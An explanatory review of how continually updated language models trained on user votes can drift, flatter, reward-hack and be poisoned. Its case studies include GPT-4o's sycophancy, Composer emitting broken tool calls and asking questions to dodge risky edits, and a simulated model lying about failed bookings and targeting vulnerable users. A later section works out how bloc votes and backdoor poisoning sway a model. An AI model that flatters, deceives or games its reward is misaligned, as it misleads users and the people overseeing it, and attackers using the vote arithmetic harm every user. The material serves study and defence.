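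The panel has to rate the same saved answers each time. Otherwise, a rise in support for short answers could mean that the new model writes better ones. Dropouts can also look like a change of preference. If a third of the members who prefer long answers quit, the share preferring short ones rises from 50% to 60% even though nobody has changed their mind. Comparing each member's ratings with their own earlier ones avoids this error, but it doesn't reveal what the people who quit now think.

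The Chatbot Arena votes show that a change in who votes can add to a change in how people judge. Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, even though the models had improved so much that an average one from the last month would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from the first. The stricter judging that Chen and colleagues measured on unchanged models had offset the improvement. Among the 24,508 voter identifiers seen over at least a month, the share of such votes rose by 1.90 points a month, so turnover among voters can't be the whole explanation. Newcomers were also stricter the later they arrived. The share among first recorded votes was 1.25 points higher with each successive month of arrival.

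These identifiers come from network addresses, so one identifier may cover several people. The study also had no comparison group of people who hadn't encountered newer AI. Model quality on the site rose almost linearly, so the data can't separate the effect of using better models from the effect of anything else that grew over the same months. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would expose people to stronger or weaker AI, have them rate the same saved answers and follow up later.

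### What change-point tests can say

A change-point test estimates when the process that generates a series of data changed. Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, developed one for Bradley-Terry comparisons. It divides the series into segments, fits separate scores to each segment, and chooses the division that minimises

misfit + c · (number of segments),

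where misfit is the negative log-likelihood and c is a penalty that discourages needless cuts. In the chatbot example, suppose there are 1,000 votes at 50% followed by 1,000 at 60%. Cutting the series at the change reduces the misfit by about 10. With only 100 votes on each side, it reduces the misfit by about 1. If c is 5, the test reports a change in the first case but not in the second.

The proof that this method finds the right changes requires them to be large enough and far enough apart. The requirement is on the spacing multiplied by the square of the change's size, so a change half as large needs four times the spacing. In simulations with ten items and 500 comparisons between changes, the method found the correct number of changes in all 100 trials and dated them to within about nine comparisons on average. These changes were drastic, though, and one of them reversed the entire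 ranking.

The method returns dates and scores, but not causes. Li and colleagues applied it to basketball results from 1980 to 2016, and it divided them into eight periods. The Chicago Bulls had the highest score in one period and the lowest in the next, which began in 1998. Li and colleagues point out that Michael Jordan retired that year, but they know this from basketball history, since the test used only the results of games.

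*Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates* (Han and Lee, 2024) adds measured features of the items to the pairwise comparison model. For a chatbot, the features could include answer length, and the test might then show that length began to have less effect on votes in March. That would narrow down what changed, but not why, because the features describe the answers and not the voters. Testing phone and desktop votes separately would rule out a shift in the mix of those two groups as the cause, but not a shift in the mix of groups that nobody recorded.

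The developer of a busy product can detect a shift in preference long before anyone can know whether it will last. CUSUM, a standard sequential test, updates a running total after each vote, here of the evidence that an option's share of the vote has moved from 50% to 60%. If the developer allows one false alarm per 100 million votes, the test needs about 900 votes to detect that change, which a product with a million votes a day collects in under 90 seconds. More traffic speeds up detection but doesn't shorten a three-month follow-up to check whether the shift lasted.

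### When the model changes its voters

A control group that stays on the old model can show that the new one influenced its users, but not whether the developer should then follow their original preferences or the new ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this question with a model called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in a state s and the person is in a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI takes an action a, which may change both s and θ. The person's reward for an action, R_θ(s, a, s′), depends on θ as well as on the states of the world before and after the action, so the same action can be good by the person's present standards and bad by earlier ones.

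In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, he rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates them at +100. If doing nothing counts as 0, showing them for ten steps has three different values:

- −1,000 by his initial preferences, which object at every step
- −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 by the preferences he has at each step
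- 1,000 by his final preferences, which approve of every step, including the first.

An AI that maximises the second total should convert Bob whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Bob is then sincerely satisfied, and his votes reflect this.

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing a person's preferences with how they would have evolved if the AI had always done nothing. This baseline is the theoretical counterpart of the control group, although a group still using last month's chatbot is not entirely free of AI influence. They then compare eight objectives an AI could pursue.

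| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Those the person started with | Can lock old preferences in |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Rules out the AI helping people to better preferences, yet can still reward influence |
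| Constrained real-time reward | Those at that step, but the AI may not alter how they evolve | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those at that step, with later steps ignored | Still rewards clickbait and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All the sets the person could have, none of which may rate the AI worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

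Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of these objectives either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They adapt a counterexample from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that judging by initial preferences can be unsafe. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that serves his initial ambition encourages him to write and then keeps him at it, however unhappy he becomes. ParetoUD avoids anything that any of a person's possible selves would consider harmful. In Bob's case, that leaves only inaction, because his two selves disagree about everything else.

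Small examples like these show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in a real product. They also make the problem easier than it is by assuming that the designer knows exactly how preferences respond to the AI. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing preferences.

Planning further ahead is only a partial remedy. An AI that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can account for the later loss of trust. But a longer horizon also gives the AI more time to benefit from influencing people. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple setting in which a person can change once and never change back. If the AI can earn a higher average reward from the changed person than from the unchanged one, every optimal strategy over a long enough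 horizon involves changing the person. OpenAI's promise to give weight to long-term satisfaction therefore addresses flattery that users later regret, but not influence that they come to endorse.

Such influence can occur in continual post-training even if the AI doesn't plan it. If one version happens to shift its users' views, their next votes reflect the shift, and the next round trains on those votes. This is an inference from how the update cycle works. None of the eight objectives describes the cycle exactly, though Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF to the final and myopic objectives.

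### Can a model lock old views in?

A model that ignores new votes has the opposite fault, because the people who rated its first version keep deciding how it behaves even after most of its users have come to disagree with them. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, so serving those preferences means keeping him one. If he recovers, the AI serves them best by converting him again. Carroll and colleagues add that retraining the reward model periodically may not help, because by then the person may sincerely ask for more of the same.

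*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that retraining can itself entrench beliefs. Models learn people's beliefs and repeat them back, then learn from the people those answers have influenced. In the paper's mathematical model, N − 1 users and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. The users make noisy measurements and report their beliefs to the AI, which combines them and broadcasts the result. The AI gives each report weight a, and each user gives the broadcast weight b. The users treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier reports, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

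Each round trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies the confidence in a report by (N − 1)·a·b. If this product is at most 1, beliefs converge on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the echo of earlier reports grows exponentially while real evidence grows only in proportion to time, and the group becomes certain of a wrong value. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 when the weights a and b are both just above 0.1. At a product of 1.1, the echo of the first reports grows about 14,000-fold in 100 round trips. The proof concerns beliefs about a fact, so applying it to tastes extends the result, since a preference for short answers has no true value to converge on.

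Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which GPT-4.1 Nano played both 100 people and an authority they consulted. The authority's only information was the people's statements. On all four topics, including population decline and a US Supreme Court ruling on campaign spending, opinion converged near one end of the scale. The simulated people had instructions about how far to trust the authority and received no outside evidence, so convergence among real people could be much weaker.

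Their evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed 837,989 WildChat conversations, recorded over a year on a site that gave access to ChatGPT models. They measured how varied users' messages were in concepts related to morality, politics or religion, and tested whether the trend bent downwards when the site switched to a new model version. On their main measure, it did at all three switches, but at the last switch only two of six measures showed a statistically significant fall. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six estimates were negative but only two were significant. Over the whole year, variety on the main measure fell among GPT-4 conversations and rose among GPT-3.5 ones.

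Like a change-point test, this design can show that something changed at a known date but can't establish the cause. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. As of December 2026, there appears to be no direct published reply. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), a related later paper, tests a possible remedy by training models to be less sensitive to reports that derive from AI output. In a simulated feedback loop, this reduced drift and two measures of error by an average of 65–77% for Qwen models and 79–91% for Phi models. To use this method, a developer would first have to know which human opinions came from an AI, which votes don't record.

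### Tastes and safety norms

For ordinary tastes, such as answer length or tone, there is strong reason to follow the newest preferences. The people who vote are mostly the people who live with the result, they quickly notice if they dislike it, and the developer can reverse the change. Often the majority doesn't need to decide for everyone either. If 60% prefer short answers, a setting can accommodate the other 40%. Personalisation doesn't remove the risk of lock-in, however. Qiu and colleagues argue that it merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

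A majority of recent votes has less authority over safety norms. If someone asks a chatbot to find a stranger's home address, the stranger can't rate the answer. Votes on dangerous requests come largely from the people who make them, who are a poor sample of everyone the answers affect, and some of the harm is irreversible.

The difference can be put as a threshold. Let p be the probability that a shift in votes reflects a change the model ought to follow. Suppose following it brings a gain G if it does and a loss L if it doesn't. Following the votes is worthwhile on average only if

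p > L/(G + L).

For answer length, a mistaken update may do about as much harm as a correct one would do good, so the probability that the preference has really changed only has to exceed 50% to justify updating. If a mistaken update to a safety norm would do 99 times as much harm as a correct one would do good, that probability has to exceed 99%. More votes of the same kind can't provide that confidence, because a fad, a new audience and the model's own influence can all produce them.

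Safety norms shouldn't stay fixed. A model may refuse harmless medical questions because its first raters were too cautious, and a rise in complaints is a good reason to review the rule. But the developer can decide whether to change it deliberately, after consulting a panel of people who don't use the product, rather than letting it change through the next training round. Many cases fall between taste and safety. Flattery looks like a matter of taste, but it can affect what people believe about their health or their work. Chen and colleagues recommend that platforms report a measure with a fixed standard alongside one that follows users' current standard. For flattery, a widening gap between the two would be a sign that the model or its users had changed, and that the panel was worth consulting before the next update.

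## What has happened when deployed models were trained on user feedback?

The best-documented case in which user votes helped make a deployed model worse is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI began rolling it out on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and late that night its staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement.

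### How the flattery got through

OpenAI scores answers with several reward signals during reinforcement learning, and their relative weights shape the result. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

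An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a candid one, while the thumbs reward scores it 0.5 above. If the primary reward has 90% of the weight and the thumbs reward has the rest, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.22 lower than the candid one's. If the primary reward's weight falls to 60% and the individual scores stay the same, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.02 higher. With β = 0.1, this change multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by eleven in the exact solution to the RLHF objective.

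Before launch, offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests (randomised comparisons with the current version) seemed to like it. But the A/B results include thumbs ratings, which the update had added to the reward, so a model trained to earn approval would probably do well on them whether or not its advice was better. No deployment test measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

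The company promised to treat problems of personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, offer interested users an early trial, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates.

The cause is less certain than the timeline because OpenAI hasn't published the weights of its reward signals or an experiment that removed one change at a time. It blamed "short-term feedback" but hasn't disclosed any weighting of votes by date. Its account therefore supports the conclusion that users' immediate reactions outweighed the primary reward, which served as an anchor, but not that newer votes counted for more than older ones.

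Language models have continued to flatter users since that update. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, the Russian journalist Губайловский describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half of the weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but the tendency to agree with users had grown.

### Two faults in Composer

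Cursor's much faster cycle produced a different kind of fault. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report that the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. They give no sample sizes or absolute rates, so the practical size of these gains is hard to judge.

The first fault involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. The training system originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those examples never received a negative reward.

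Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a valid attempt has an expected reward of −0.4, so training makes valid attempts at such tasks less likely. Other outputs then become more likely, including broken calls, which training never penalizes. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

The second fault led Composer to ask more clarifying questions and make fewer edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid losing reward on a risky edit by asking a question instead. Some questions are useful, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask more never reversed. Jackson and colleagues write that editing rates would have fallen steeply without intervention. The engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function.

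Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, also gets zero reward for doing nothing, but Cursor intended Tab to make fewer suggestions. Jackson and colleagues report that the retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore. A missing autocomplete suggestion barely affects a programmer, but an agent that won't edit is much less useful, and Composer's reward didn't account for that.

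Both Composer faults can be interpreted as feedback missing in one direction, though Jackson and colleagues call them reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. As in a failure of persistent excitation, the consequences of one kind of behaviour never reached the training data. The penalties Composer did receive pushed it towards behaviour that carried none. This differs from windup, because Composer didn't become oversensitive. The interpretation fits the broken calls better than the questions, because adding the missing negative examples fixed the calls, while fixing the questions required a different reward.

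### Do real users expose a bad reward?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

Their argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, but in both of their examples it did not. Neither example shows users reporting the problem. Monitoring revealed the fall in editing, and Jackson and colleagues don't explain how the broken calls were discovered. The argument is still plausible for code, because a programmer can usually see that a task has failed. It is weaker for conversation, where users may like the fault, as they seem to have done in OpenAI's A/B tests.

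Some errors are also too small for an overall reward to correct. In its account of Composer 2.5, Cursor notes that one call to a nonexistent tool, among hundreds of valid calls, barely changes the final reward. Its engineers therefore insert a hint at the faulty step, such as a list of the available tools. They then train the model, at that step only, towards the probabilities it outputs with the hint.

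### An earlier warning from simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested a similar feedback loop in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). In each round, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct talked to simulated users, another language model supplied the users' positive or negative ratings, and the researchers trained the next version on the results. Although the starting model had been safety-trained, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users, who couldn't check, that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged violence or drug use when users wanted approval for it.

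The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward such answers. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. An average over all conversations would hardly reveal the problem either, because giving every one of those users a harmful answer would raise the overall rate by only two percentage points.

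Two attempted remedies partly backfired. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the false booking claims, but the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking.

Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. But all the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues claim only that some minorities of real users might plausibly give such ratings. They used fresh feedback in every round and did not compare it with older feedback, so their study of exploitable ratings does not test the effect of recency.

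The GPT-4o update later showed the mildest of these effects, excessive agreement, in a real product. OpenAI did not report that the model singled out vulnerable users. It found that memory of a user sometimes made flattery worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory could supply the kind of background information that the simulated model used to target particular users.

### Training on hearts

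*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training on reactions from Meta AI users, who can attach a heart to a reply. About 0.1% of replies receive one. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

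| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The "bye" column shows reward hacking. People often leave a heart when they end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user typing gibberish.

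Still, farewells probably explain little of the gain. That version produced about 20,800 more "bye" replies per million than the baseline. If each had an extra 0.1% chance of receiving a heart, they would account for about 21 of the 280 additional hearts. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone.

They report no visible reward hacking in the middle version, which improved on the baseline by 9.7% in heart reactions. But it also said "bye" nearly three times as often and asked about half as many follow-up questions, which a developer who looked only at hearts would have missed.

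Han and colleagues also suggest using the predicted heart rate, alongside other checks, to decide whether to release a model. Across ten earlier models, none of them trained for hearts, the predicted rates correlated at 0.95 with the actual rates. But a high prediction is weaker evidence that a model is good once the model has been trained to raise it. The version with the highest predicted heart rate was also the least helpful.

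### Eight live updates of a social chatbot

Nie and colleagues updated Meta's social chat characters over a longer period, deploying eight successive versions between August 2024 and April 2025. They tested each version for seven days against the one it would replace. Seven of the eight versions increased engagement. The exception, version 12, left the breadth of engagement (how regularly people used the characters) almost unchanged and reduced its depth (how much active users did) by 2.9%.

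The reward model scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as unsafe. Emoji use had also risen sharply around version 12, and they reduced it in later versions.

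Nie and colleagues also tested whether predicted thumbs-ups could serve as a direct reward, but decided against it and now use them only to help rank candidate answers. Users often saved their thumbs-up for the final answer rather than giving it to a useful clarifying question. They also tended to vote at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Nie and colleagues connect this to the sycophancy in ChatGPT, and it matches the pattern of hearts and farewells that Han and colleagues found.

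Nie and colleagues ran a rare direct test of recency. Starting from the same model, they used reinforcement learning to train it on prompts from either the latest version's users or users of earlier versions. Training on the recent prompts increased depth of engagement by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6% compared with the older prompts. The test varied the age of the prompts but not the age of the judgements about answers.

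For judgements, new comparisons clearly helped, but there was no need to discount the old ones. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5% of one set of September's choices but only 57.2% of October's. A model trained on everything up to December scored 74.2% on both September's and December's choices. These choices came from trained annotators working under nearly constant guidelines, so the result doesn't show whether ordinary users' preferences had drifted.

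Training on recent prompts can also reinforce a model's own habits. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model saw, so that it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the model copying and amplifying the style of earlier turns in the conversations.

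### Small models retrained every night

Experiments with simulated users show what happens when nobody restores an earlier version. In one of Kongsilp's shopping experiments, the system mistook polite farewells such as "thank you so much for trying" for approval, and three of five models were trained on them on the first night. By the next day their scores had fallen to between 0 and 3 out of 100, and they never recovered. Nearly everything they learned afterwards also came from failed attempts. A likely reason is that a model that almost always fails produces almost no successes to learn from, so new data keep reinforcing the fault.

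Correct feedback can also cause damage if it covers only some tasks. Kongsilp trained customer-service models only on conversations that had truly succeeded, about three quarters of which involved airlines. The larger models' success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which were not in the training data. Telecom scores fell in all six runs, three for each of two model sizes. This looks like interference, but the tests were small, and Kongsilp did not run untrained models for comparison.

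Some evidence from real conversations is positive. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) starts from the observation that a user's next message often shows what was wrong with the previous answer. The method compares the model's original answer with what it would have written had it already seen that message, and trains the model on the difference. Training on WildChat conversations this way improved scores for alignment and instruction following without weakening other abilities. However, these gains were measured on standard benchmarks, the kind of test that failed to detect the targeted harm in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

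### How quickly did anyone notice?

The case that took longest to diagnose involved a style reward, not user votes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A check of its verbal tics showed that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175%, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

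The company found the first clue to the cause only after GPT-5.4, in March 2026. One reward, meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, had favoured answers with such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, and engineers then reused some of the affected outputs as training examples. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it had the habit too.

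| Fault | What revealed it | Time to notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: flattery | Testers' unease before launch, then early use and user feedback | About three days after rollout began |
| Composer: broken tool calls | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Composer: too few edits | Monitoring | Not disclosed |
| Meta AI: farewells | Staff reading the answers | Not disclosed |
| Meta characters, version 12: weaker engagement | Conflicting reward-model scores and an A/B test | A seven-day test |
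| ChatGPT: goblins | User complaints and word counts | Seen in November 2025, cause found about four months later |

Half of the times in the table are missing or imprecise, so it can't show which kind of monitoring is fastest. But the reward being optimised was a poor way to detect faults. Thumbs ratings looked good for the flattering GPT-4o, hearts increased as Meta AI became less helpful, and version 12 had an unusually high reward-model score on user conversations. The faults usually showed up outside that reward, such as in an editing rate, in a second set of conversations or when a person read the answers.

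A faster cycle leaves less time for such checks. OpenAI took three days to recognise the problem, and a model updated every five hours would go through about fourteen updates in that time. If each had used new votes as a reward, as the April update did, most would have trained the model on reactions to a version that was already flattering its users.

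## How much can a few hostile users move a continually updated model?

All the faults described above can arise without hostile users. A group that sets out to change a model can coordinate, and recency weighting lets it gain further influence by choosing when to vote. Simple arithmetic shows how much influence it can gain over a linear estimator. Most of the evidence on language models comes from experiments that did not weight examples by date.

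### The arithmetic of a bloc vote

In a running average with forgetting factor λ, the latest n votes carry 1 − λ^n of the weight. It therefore takes 69 consecutive votes on one question to outweigh all earlier votes at λ = 0.99, and 693 at λ = 0.999.

On a busy question, other people keep voting, so an unbroken run is unlikely. If hostile votes make up a fraction f of those coming in, n of them hold about

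f · (1 − λ^(n/f))

of the weight. While the attack is short compared with the effective memory, this is close to n(1−λ), so the count matters. Once the attack outlasts the memory, the weight levels off at f, the hostile share. The table assumes that 10,000 honest votes came first.

| Hostile votes | Weight with no forgetting | Weight at λ = 0.99 | Weight at λ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 in a row | 0.7% | 50% | 7% |
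| 69, one vote in ten | 0.6% | 10% | 5% |
| 693 in a row | 6.5% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 693, one vote in ten | 4% | 10% | 10% |

After the attack stops, its weight halves with every 69 honest votes at λ = 0.99 and every 693 at λ = 0.999, as long as honest users keep voting on that question.

At a million votes a day, 69 votes arrive in about six seconds, so a small group could hardly dominate a popular subject. But a subject that comes up once in 10,000 requests would get only about a hundred votes a day. A few hundred accounts could outvote everyone else on it unless the developer caps each account's influence.

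Windup makes a subject even more vulnerable when nobody else rates it. In the earlier two-direction example, the refusal score was 0.95 after 500 steps without a vote. Three hostile votes in a row would lower it to 0.17. Later votes on other subjects wouldn't restore it, and an honest vote on the same subject might never come. If one did arrive after another 500 steps, it would move the score about 98% of the way back to that vote's value.

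### What ordinary accounts achieved

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines what someone with an ordinary account could do to a language model that learns from votes. The attacker chooses the prompts and votes on the model's answers, but can't write those answers or access the training system. The researchers simulated this feedback, mixed it with an ordinary feedback dataset and trained 7-billion-parameter models on the mixture. They mainly used KTO, a method that learns from individual upvotes and downvotes instead of comparisons between answers.

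In one test, 10% of 2,000 training items were hostile feedback promoting false claims about invented entities. Before training, the model chose a false statement over a true one 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack. Guessing would give 50%, so the lower figure suggests that the model had no preference between true and false statements, rather than believing the false ones. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so that test would not have revealed the attack.

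Another test used false financial news. Before training, the model chose the false option 34% of the time. Training on 2,000 items, of which 200 (10%) were hostile, raised this to 80.7%. With 100 hostile items and 10,000 ordinary ones, or about 1% hostile, the figure was still 73%.

Hillel and colleagues suggest that the hostile items all push the model the same way, while ordinary feedback concerns other things and doesn't counteract them. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, the attackers supplied nearly all the data relevant to the change they caused, as in the example of a subject nobody else rates.

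The effects were much weaker when the model had to write an answer instead of choosing one. For the invented entities and the financial news, the model went back to its earlier answers even after training on sets of up to 5,000 items, 40% of them hostile. In a preliminary run with 5,000 hostile items out of 10,000, 16% of the answers contained the false claim. Under DPO, the effect was 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call these results comparable to KTO's, but the multiple-choice figure is far below KTO's 51%.

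The exception was insecure code. With 200 hostile items among 2,000, 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended coding tasks contained the security flaw. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to reinforce something a model already tends to do than to make it accept a new claim. By the same reasoning, hostile votes might increase flattery more easily than implant a fact, though the experiments did not test this.

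Preference training could implant false claims. When the researchers put false answers directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do, the model repeated them in 93% of its open-ended answers. The attack was less effective when the attacker could only vote on the model's own answers.

The results show that votes alone can change more than a model's style. But all these models were small, and the researchers trained them offline on fixed datasets, without the filters a commercial developer might use, so the results don't show that a few hundred accounts could do the same to a large product.

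### Does the count matter, or the share?

The financial-news result resembles a finding from much larger experiments on poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents that taught each model to write gibberish after a particular phrase, a hidden behaviour known as a backdoor. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

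Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch languages after a trigger phrase, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate above 80%. This held for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

But a secret trigger phrase is an extreme case. It never appears in the clean data, so no clean example contradicts what the attacker teaches. When many honest users rate a subject, their votes do contradict the attacker's, so the share of hostile votes should matter more. That is an inference, but *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes a simplified model that behaves similarly. In that model, each training example informs one direction. If every direction receives many examples, chance differences average out and the poisoned share is about the same in each. If examples are scarce, most directions receive no poisoned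 examples and a few receive one.

Other results also suggest that no single number of poisoned examples applies to every attack. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds data may need a large poisoned set to mislead offline RLHF. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples explains the results on its own. With the number of poisoned examples fixed, adding clean examples of the same kind could strengthen the implanted trait. When the clean examples were general instructions instead, the model almost never showed the trait. This fits poorly with the idea that unrelated data have no effect on an attack.

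None of these experiments weighted examples by a forgetting factor. In a linear estimator, forgetting removes the protection of a large archive of honest votes, so a short burst of hostile votes only has to be large relative to the effective memory. If the developer sets that memory in days instead of votes, growing traffic helps again, because a burst of fixed size becomes a smaller share of each day's votes.

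A language model's learning rate acts partly like the step size in a running average. Souly and colleagues found that cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed to compromise GPT-3.5 Turbo from 20 to 90, a factor of 4.5. The same cut to the step size in a running average would raise the number of votes needed about sixteenfold.

The order of the examples also mattered. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a constant learning rate, 100 or more poisoned examples at the end of training were very effective, while those at the start mostly failed. Spreading them throughout worked best, which simple forgetting would not explain. When the learning rate fell steadily during training, poisoned examples at the end had much less effect because the last steps were small. How much a vote influences a continually updated model may therefore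 depend on its position within a training round as well as its date.

### Guarantees against an attacker who adapts

An attacker who watches a model change can adjust the next vote accordingly. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, prove that such an attacker can steer an online RLHF algorithm to an inferior policy with little manipulation. They also design an algorithm that is robust to any attacker whose total manipulation stays within a fixed limit.

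Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate a limit on the long-run damage when a fixed share of the data is hostile. At each step, the new example is hostile with probability ε. The attacker knows every update so far and can choose any hostile example within set limits. One of the learning rules they analyse is

θ_new = (1 − η) · θ + η · z,

where z is the new example and η the step size. This is the running average again, with λ = 1 − η.

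To get a guarantee, they choose a function V of the estimate and look for a number c such that

loss(θ) + average V(θ_new) − V(θ) ≤ c

for every possible estimate and every permitted hostile example. When these inequalities are added up over many steps, the V terms cancel except at the beginning and the end. The long-run average loss therefore can't exceed c, whatever the attacker does. Bose and colleagues use a quadratic V, which makes it practical to compute a bound. They call the result a certificate.

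If attackers cast a fixed share of the votes, that share limits how much they can bias the running average. Suppose honest users are evenly split on short answers, and 1% of all votes come from attackers who always favour short answers. The estimate then averages 50.5% in the long run, whatever the value of λ. A shorter memory makes the estimate fluctuate more but doesn't increase the average shift.

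However, the certificate assumes that each example is hostile independently of the others. Even at ε = 5%, a run of 69 hostile votes would practically never happen by chance. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a group that saves its votes for a single burst, which is when recency weighting helps an attacker most.

Bose and colleagues also tested their method on reward learning, using HelpSteer, a public dataset of answers scored for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They trained a linear reward on a pretrained network's features, reduced to the 30 directions along which the features varied most. Both the certificates and simulated attacks showed that a poorly chosen step size and penalty on large parameters left the reward model vulnerable. Certificates can therefore help a developer choose safer settings before an attack. But these certificates cover a linear reward on fixed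 features, and they leave deep networks to future work.

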